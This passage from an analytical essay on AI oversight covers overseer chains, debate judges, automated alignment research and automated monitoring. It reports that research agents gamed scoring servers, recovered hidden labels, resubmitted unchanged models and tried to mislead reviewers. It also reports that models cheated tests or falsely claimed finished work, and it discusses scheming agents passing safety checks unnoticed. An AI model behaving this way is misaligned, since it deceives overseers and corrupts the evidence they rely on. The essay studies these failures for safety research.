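Resolving disagreements also removes a warning that answers may be wrong. At the start, the two models disagreed on every question, and a developer could have sent all of them to an expert. By the end, they disagreed on only 12 out of 619. The models' stated confidence was a poor substitute for this warning. The researchers converted it to a probability, with "high" counting as 75 per cent, and measured the squared error. For GLM-4.6, the error was about 0.07 when its answer was right and about 0.54 when it was wrong. A model that always reported high confidence would have errors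 of 0.06 and 0.56. Unless GLM-4.6 often reported low confidence, it must have reported high confidence almost every time, whether it was right or not.

### Chains of overseers

Nested oversight is meant to supervise a very capable system in stages. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, and if this works, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next, so no single overseer has to supervise a model far beyond its own ability.

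Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how well such chains would work. They gave each model two Elo ratings, the kind used to rank chess players. One rates its skill as an overseer, and the other its skill at defeating oversight. If the overseer's rating is E_o and the other model's is E_m, the chance that oversight succeeds is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_m − E_o)/400)).

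With equal ratings, the chance is 50 per cent. An overseer that is 400 points behind succeeds about 9 per cent of the time.

They then asked how each rating depends on a model's general ability g, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes. They proposed a curve with three parts. Up to some level g₁, the model is too weak to do the task and its rating stays at a minimum, E₁. From g₁ to g₂, the rating rises linearly with slope α and equals E₁ + α(g − g₁). If α is 0.5, 200 points of general ability in this range add 100 points of skill at oversight. Above g₂, the rating stops rising.

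The flat part at the top resembles a competence ceiling, since the model becomes more capable without becoming a better overseer. Once the first overseer reaches the flat part, replacing it with a more capable model doesn't help, and Engels and colleagues show that a single step of oversight is then best.

In their debate tests, the judge's rating usually rose with general ability, while the debaters' ratings stayed roughly flat. This is encouraging because smarter debaters were not harder to judge. But when the final model was 400 points more capable than the first overseer, the estimated success rate was only 51.7 per cent, even with the best number of steps, and a judge that picked a side at random would succeed 50 per cent of the time. In three other tests of oversight, the estimates were between 9 and 14 per cent.

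These figures are rough. The models ranged from 1,103 to 1,377 on Chatbot Arena, so a 400-point gap is wider than any the researchers could observe. The debate tests used 20 questions from each of four datasets, and all the models date from early 2025 or before. The basic problem doesn't depend on the exact numbers, though, because a chain works only if every step does. If each step succeeds with the same probability, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is that probability raised to the power of the number of steps.

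| Chance that one step succeeds | Five steps | Ten steps | Steps until failure is more likely than success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 69 |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 14 |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 7 |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 4 |

Smaller steps are each safer, but a developer needs more of them. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over a model of equal general ability, each point of general ability adds one point to both ratings, and the final model is 400 points ahead of the first overseer. With one step, the overseer and the model are evenly matched, so oversight succeeds half the time. With two steps, each succeeds 76 per cent of the time, so both succeed 58 per cent of the time. With three steps, each succeeds 82 per cent of the time, so all three succeed 56 per cent of the time. Two steps is therefore the best choice, but oversight still fails 42 per cent of the time.

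The multiplication assumes the steps are independent, but Engels and colleagues note that real steps may depend on each other in ways that make errors build up or cancel out. If every overseer in the chain came from the same family of models, one blind spot could affect all of them.

Similar arithmetic applies when a single review is split into many small checks. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider a person who checks a model's claim in rounds and rejects it as soon as one check fails. In one of their examples, the model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule violates one of its 20 requirements, checking a requirement at random finds the problem 5 per cent of the time, so the reviewer needs 59 random checks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. But if the reviewer wrongly rejects a sound requirement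 in 1 per cent of checks, a perfect schedule will pass all 59 only 55 per cent of the time. Splitting a review therefore helps only if the smaller checks are easy enough to carry out almost perfectly.

### When the critic is a copy of the judge

A self-taught judge would probably have a critic made from the same model. If both have the same limits, the critic can't be better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, so the first condition given by Elasky and colleagues fails.

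One experiment came close to testing this by using Qwen3.5-122B, instead of Qwen3.5-35B, to judge debates between Qwen3.5-122B models. Debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, and with the simpler instructions it was only 1.9, too small to distinguish from chance. The judge's macro-F1 with debate barely changed, from 83.3 to 83.7, while its score under consultancy rose from 69.2 to 80.5. The critic had brought the weaker judge up to about the critic's level, so a judge that started near that level had little to gain. A critic can therefore raise a judge above the judge's own ceiling, but in these experiments the critic's ability limited how far.

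A copy of the judge might still have an advantage if it can do something the judge can't, such as spend more computation. When the Qwen3.5-122B judge saw the critic's opening position as well as the answer, it scored about 5 points higher than when it saw the answer alone, so a second look by the same model helped. But the extra computation has to go into checking. Elasky and colleagues also added a second consultant that argued for its own answer, which didn't reliably improve results for the larger Qwen pair and made the smaller judge worse. More checking also won't remove an error that the model makes every time.

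Tools could give the critic information that neither copy has. In one debate, a critic traced a correct program by hand, left out a line that updates a counter, and concluded that the program printed −1 when it prints 3. It repeated the mistake after the proposer pointed it out. Running the program would have settled the matter. Invented objections like this one accounted for between 3 and 11 per cent of the critics' decisions on coding problems. Tools help a critic most when they can test one objection but not the entire answer, for example by recalculating a single figure from an experiment.

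The critic could also read material that the judge doesn't see, as in the experiments with hidden stories. An AI agent may produce logs too long for a judge to read on every task. A critic with the same ability as the judge could read them all and quote the few lines that matter, and the judge could check the quotations. This seems the most realistic way for a copy to meet the first condition, because the critic's advantage comes from what it has read. The judge still couldn't tell if the critic left out relevant lines, unless another critic had a reason to find them.

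Finally, the critic could come from a different model family. Jiang and colleagues paired models from different families, and on some sets of questions their discussions led to more right answers than either model gave alone. But the researchers kept only questions on which one of the two models was right. Goel and colleagues found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more accurate, even when they come from different companies. When both models give the same wrong answer, there is no disagreement to prompt the judge to look again.

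## Automated alignment research: trials and the case for undetected errors

Shared mistakes are especially dangerous in research on whether AI systems are safe, because people may not notice them until the next system is already in use. Still, a leading proposal for aligning very capable AI is to have AI agents do a growing share of this research.

### Where the plan needs a judge

Bowkis and colleagues describe the plan as a series of agents, each more capable than the last. Agent 0 and human researchers look for ways to align Agent 1 and gather evidence about whether they have succeeded. They combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent 1 is scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If the probability is low enough, developers deploy Agent 1, which then helps to assess Agent 2. The plan assumes that Agent 0 isn't scheming, and its proponents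 hope that each new agent will be only slightly more capable than the one before.

People hand over more of the alignment research to each new generation of AI agents. Early on, agents write code, run experiments and search for misbehaviour, while people choose the research questions and decide what the results mean. Later, agents invent new measures of alignment and write much of the safety assessment. People then act more like a funding body that reads reports and allocates resources.

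Alignment research requires judgment in choosing which ideas to try, checking whether each result is right, and combining the results into an assessment. Mistakes in these tasks have very different consequences. A badly chosen idea wastes an experiment, but a false result that passes review becomes part of the evidence. A mistake in combining results can lead to a false conclusion even when every result is right. A judge of limited competence could therefore be good enough to choose ideas but not to write the assessment.

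### Nine agents and a score to raise

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) avoided most of these judgments by giving agents a problem with a numerical score. The agents looked for better weak-to-strong training methods, which were scored by PGR, the share of the performance gap between the supervisor and the strong ceiling that a method recovers. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, the kind of task on which OpenAI's students had done worst. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion.

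Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each ran its own experiments, shared findings with the others on a forum, and sent predictions to a server that returned the PGR. After a combined 800 hours, their best method reached 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

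One of the agents' methods, which reached 0.78, corrects the weak supervisor's labels before training on them. It prompts the untrained student, in several wordings, to judge which answer is better, and estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on each kind of pair. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine the student's judgement with the supervisor's label and estimated error rate. Suppose the student gives answer A a 70 per cent chance of being better, but the supervisor chose B. If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time on such pairs, A still has a 61 per cent chance, so the corrected label favours A. If the supervisor is right 90 per cent of the time, A's chance falls to 21 per cent and the label stays close to B.

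Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The base model's own preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels. In the example above, a student that rated A and B equally likely would never overturn the supervisor. The researchers suspect that they questioned the model too crudely, so this single trial doesn't rule out the method for large models. Anthropic's summary of the trial calls the method the agents' most effective, although others had scored higher on the small models.

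The agents' best method transferred well to two other tasks. It reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking code, where the human-tuned methods scored about half that. Another of the agents' leading methods reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code.

The 0.97 is somewhat inflated because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and tuned their methods to the test. Some also gamed it by keeping whichever training run happened to score best, and some used the scoring server to recover hidden labels. On the maths and coding tasks, agents found ways to get the answers without using the weak supervisor. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment. According to Anthropic, the team detected and disqualified the entries that relied on them. The transfer to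 maths suggests that most of the improvement was real, but people had to read the agents' methods to find out which improvements to count.

Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. People also gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas, and their best PGR was a little under three times the human baseline. Choosing ideas therefore took little expertise here, but someone had to keep the agents from all trying the same thing.

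### Ten known faults

Weak-to-strong training is only one problem, and progress on it is unusually easy to score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents on ten problems that developers already worry about in deployed models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing ways to train a small open model. Each method got about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

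The researchers measured each failure with three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the training had closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 40, 40 and 10 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks, the geometric mean is about 25 per cent, compared with an ordinary average of 30. If one benchmark doesn't improve, the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't succeed by fixing only the easiest one. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

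For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The trained models did better on almost every failure when tested with Petri, a tool that draws a model into conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour. The Petri test is the cleanest because Chen and colleagues had used the unseen benchmark to choose among the leading methods but had not used Petri to choose anything.

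They also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, covering seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. But the people had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not test and revise it. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If 150 equally good methods were scored with random errors of about two points, the highest score would overstate the true quality by about five points. In another comparison, agents that started from the human ideas did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

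These trials still relied partly on AI judges. Some of the benchmarks use fixed rules, but in others a language model grades the answers, and a model also grades Petri's conversations. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version by Chen, Wen and Kirchner on Anthropic's blog, says that an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human, decides whether a fix works. The later version mentions only benchmarks or evaluations chosen in advance, which is more accurate because a language model can be fallible too.

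A week-long experiment on two larger models shows how people contributed by choosing the rules. Twelve agents per model tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once, as measured by Petri. The researchers foresaw that a model could look safer by refusing harmless requests, so they rejected any submission that refused measurably more than the original model. They also used a simple rule to check for gibberish, which an AI judge would not flag as harmful.

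| | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions scored | 340 | 227 |
| Best score that passed every check | 21.6 | 38.7 |
| Highest score among rejected submissions | 48.0 | 54.4 |
| Submissions rejected | 73 | 90 |
| Rejections involving excessive refusal | 69 | 84 |

Without the checks, the search would have chosen a model that was less helpful and only partly safer. As with the medical rubrics, the score left out something developers care about, but here the experiment's designers knew to add it.

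In the experiment closest to the plan, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After training on this data, that model scored 65 per cent on the Petri audit, against 72 per cent for the released version. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the two models were very close in capability, and Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same audit that supplied the final score.

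### How much a 2.4 per cent cheating rate can show

Before each run in the main August trial, a monitor read the agent's code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or learned from a larger model's answers. The monitor and the agents were all Claude Opus 4.8. After the runs, Claude Sonnet 5 searched the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, for signs of cheating, and Opus 4.8 reviewed what it flagged. They confirmed cheating in 39 records, or 2.4 per cent.

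In 26 of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned step. Some agents did more than one of these. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as winners came from these attempts.

The 2.4 per cent rate counts only the 39 cases of cheating that the monitors detected. If they caught half of all cases, the true number was 78, or about 5 per cent of attempts. If they caught a fifth, it was 195, or 12 per cent. Developers could estimate the share caught by planting known cheats in the records. If the monitors caught all of 60 planted cheats, developers could be fairly confident that the monitors missed no more than about 5 per cent of cheats like those.

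Using the same model as agent and monitor makes it harder to estimate how many cases go undetected. Goel and colleagues found that judges tend to favour answers from models like themselves, and an agent that sincerely considers a shortcut legitimate will probably explain it in terms that another copy finds convincing. Sonnet 5 provides some independence, but it belongs to the same model family, and Opus 4.8 reviews only the cases that Sonnet flags.

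Many of the detected cheats were also easy to recognise because the agent had written down what it was doing. One described resubmission as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". An agent that makes an honest mistake leaves no such record. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined agent might. The figure is therefore reasonable evidence that crude, openly planned cheating was uncommon, but very little evidence about errors that both the agent and the monitor would regard as good research.

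### Research without a fixed score

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each to an agent. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, additional computing power for experiments, and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

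The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors scored the two resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, they found similar problems.

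The agents had also asked AI reviewers to assess their drafts. Over dozens of rounds, these reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. This counts against a strict solve-rate ceiling, because the AI reviewers found real faults in work that the agents couldn't do properly. But a reviewer that rejects every paper would have given the same verdicts, and the experiment had no good papers to test whether the AI reviewers could recognise one.

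Two papers are a small sample, and neither project specifically tested alignment research. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Blind review has problems too. Kirgis and colleagues point out that when the NeurIPS conference sent the same submissions to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second run of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Human judgment is therefore an unreliable standard for grading research, even ordinary machine-learning papers.

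### The case for undetected errors

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that automated alignment research could produce a convincing but false safety assessment even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage it. They say the research has to produce a calibrated estimate of the risk from the next agent. Developers can't test this by giving a possibly dangerous system the opportunity to cause serious harm, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or smaller models deliberately trained to misbehave, and then judge how much the results reveal about the real system.

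Bowkis and colleagues call this kind of judgment a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Not all fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise. For example, people reliably recognise a picture of a bus, even though they can't easily define what makes it one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgment about it is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it.

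Later experiments corrected the physicists, but alignment researchers may not get the same chance, because an over-optimistic assessment leads to deployment and the mistake may be discovered only through a catastrophe. This premise is most plausible for a system already capable of catastrophic harm. With weaker systems, developers can learn from failures in use, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch. However, methods that pass these early tests may stop working later, when failures are too severe to learn from.

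Human researchers also make mistakes, so the argument has to explain why agents would be worse. One reason is that training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Suppose agents initially make 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 10 per cent of the subtle ones. Reviewers catch 74 of the 100 errors and miss 26. If training then cuts the obvious errors to ten but leaves all 20 subtle ones, reviewers catch 11 of 30 and miss 19. Their detection rate halves, from 74 to 37 per cent, although fewer errors get through.

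To make the research worse, training would therefore have to create new subtle errors, not just concentrate errors where reviewers miss them. This happened when policies learned to exploit AI judges. In the example, if subtle errors rise from 20 to 30, reviewers miss 28 errors in total, more than before training. Bowkis and colleagues think optimisation could make errors harder to spot in this way, but they don't measure how often it happens in research.

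They give other reasons for expecting hidden mistakes. Agents may make errors that no person would think to check for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. They can also produce research faster than people can review it carefully. Eventually they may rely on arguments that people can't follow, and reviewers would then have no way to find the mistakes.

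Models already misreport their work on some tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures for impossible coding tasks from system cards, the safety documents that companies publish with their new models. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. The two figures measure different behaviour, so they don't show which model is more honest. Because the tasks had no honest solution, the rates for ordinary work are probably much lower. In alignment research, however, an agent may well face a question it can't answer, and its reviewer may not know that the agent can't answer it.

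### Ten papers and one assumption

Papers that are all correct can still support a false conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but that all depend on the same theory of how AI models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may lose their value as evidence.

To put numbers on this, suppose developers begin by giving the next agent a 20 per cent chance of scheming. Each paper reports a test that an honest model passes 90 per cent of the time and a scheming model passes 45 per cent of the time. A pass is therefore twice as likely from an honest model. The agent passes all ten tests. If the papers are independent, the evidence favours honesty by a factor of

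2¹⁰ = 1,024.

The odds of scheming fall from 1 to 4 to about 1 to 4,100, so the estimated probability is 0.02 per cent.

Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is wrong, whether or not the agent is scheming. If it is wrong, a scheming model passes every test as easily as an honest one, and the ten passes reveal nothing. The evidence then favours honesty by a factor of only

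1 / (0.9/1,024 + 0.1) ≈ 9.9.

The probability of scheming is about 2.5 per cent, a hundred times the first estimate. The papers contain no mistakes, and each correctly states what its test would show if the theory holds.

More research of the same kind hardly helps. Another ten papers that pass would reduce the independent estimate to about one in four million, but the correct estimate would only fall from 2.46 to 2.44 per cent. A single paper of the same strength that didn't depend on the theory would halve it, to about 1.2 per cent. Cheap agents make it easy to produce the ten papers, which may make the assessment look much stronger, but developers need the one that doesn't depend on the theory.

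The shared assumption is hard to find when every author and reviewer holds it. Agents built from the same model share training data and habits of reasoning, and human reviewers share theories and blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues also note that a group of papers can depend on each other even when no two appear related. An agent could simplify the combination by selecting a few key papers, but the assessment would then depend on its judgment about which papers matter.

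They also don't think existing oversight methods solve the problem. Debate can help a judge check a particular claim, but it doesn't show how to combine many uncertain claims whose errors are related. Breaking the assessment into smaller questions still leaves some that need judgment, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. Developers' remaining option is to train agents on an easier task, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the agents also become better at designing new ones. Developers can't confirm that this has worked unless they can already tell a good new test from a bad one.

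### Let people choose the measures

The two Anthropic trials suggest a simpler division of labour, in which people decide what to measure and agents search for ways to improve it. Wen and colleagues argue that this kind of automation is already practical. A ceiling on AI judges would do little damage here, provided the measure doesn't rely on an AI judge. If the measure is good, the agent doesn't need to be good at choosing ideas, because it can try hundreds of bad ones.

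The evidence supports this view fairly well for known faults with good benchmarks. The evidence is weaker for faults that nobody has identified yet, since agents have nothing to optimise. Chen and colleagues list this among the limits of their approach, along with faults that may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Testing for those could be so slow that alignment research falls behind capabilities research, where feedback comes faster. Designing the measure is also a fuzzy task. People anticipated excessive refusals in the August trial, but not the ways that agents would game the scores in April.

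More ambitiously, Anthropic suggests that if agents discover weak-to-strong methods that work across many subjects, developers could use them to train agents to evaluate research that has no clear measure of success. These evaluators might become better judges than the people or models that taught them, which would raise the ceiling on AI judges instead of working around it.

This argument has a gap because calculating PGR requires true labels. Developers could show that a method works on tasks with known answers, but they would have to assume that it works on other tasks too. The best method's score dropped by half from maths to code, and another method showed no clear benefit at production scale. Fuzzy research tasks would differ even more. Human labels on the hard ones are, by definition, systematically wrong, and systematic errors are the ones a student is most likely to learn. The proposal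 may still work, but nobody has tested it on the kind of task that would require it.

### Work that Claude already leads

Developers are already giving agents more AI research, although this question remains unsettled. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

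An AI judge produced these ratings. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, an agent based on Claude classified 15,000 tasks. If it wrongly counted 8 per cent of other tasks as led by Claude, a true share of 20 per cent would appear as about 26 per cent. A constant error rate of that size can't explain the increase, because it would also have pushed February's figure to at least 8 per cent. But the error rate could have grown if more of the recent tasks were borderline cases between collaborating and leading. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

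AI systems also do most of the checking. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor examined more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, one or two in every thousand, for more automated review and passed about 50 of them to people. People therefore saw roughly one transcript in every one or two million through this route. These monitors mainly look for dangerous actions, so the figures don't show how well anyone checks the research.

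METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, has since examined one of Anthropic's real safety assessments. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had access to a private version of the report and other internal data. Its companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even experts with unusual access therefore couldn't reduce the assessment to a simple check, and outsiders can't fully repeat their reasoning.

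### Which parts a ceiling would stop

If AI judges had a competence ceiling, agents could still do much of the experimental work, such as writing code, running experiments and searching for methods that raise a trusted score. AI reviewers could still suggest objections for a person or a test to check, as they did for Kirgis and colleagues. Developers could also keep letting agents choose ideas, as long as failed experiments use few resources and the agents don't all explore the same few directions.

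Checking open-ended results is more vulnerable to a competence ceiling. Under a solve-rate ceiling, developers couldn't delegate this checking to a judge on questions that the judge's own model can't answer, and those are likely to include the questions most worth researching. Under a relative-accuracy ceiling, the judge's verdicts would be right no more often than approving every result would be. A latent-ability ceiling would be less restrictive, since each generation starts from a more capable model and can produce a more capable judge. But the judge available to assess each new agent would still come from the previous generation.

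The safety assessment would be the most dangerous part to give to a judge with any of these limits. Keeping people in charge of it wouldn't be enough, because people can share the same false assumptions. Nor would removing the ceiling on checking individual papers. A judge that checked the ten papers perfectly, one at a time, would approve them all, and an assessor who treated those approvals as independent would still report a risk of 0.02 per cent.

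A judge that recognised its limits could help even if it couldn't settle the question. If it reported that all ten papers depended on a theory it couldn't assess, developers would know that the 0.02 per cent was unreliable and could look for evidence that didn't need the theory. They would have no reason to look for such evidence if the judge was as confident about the theory as it was about the experiments.
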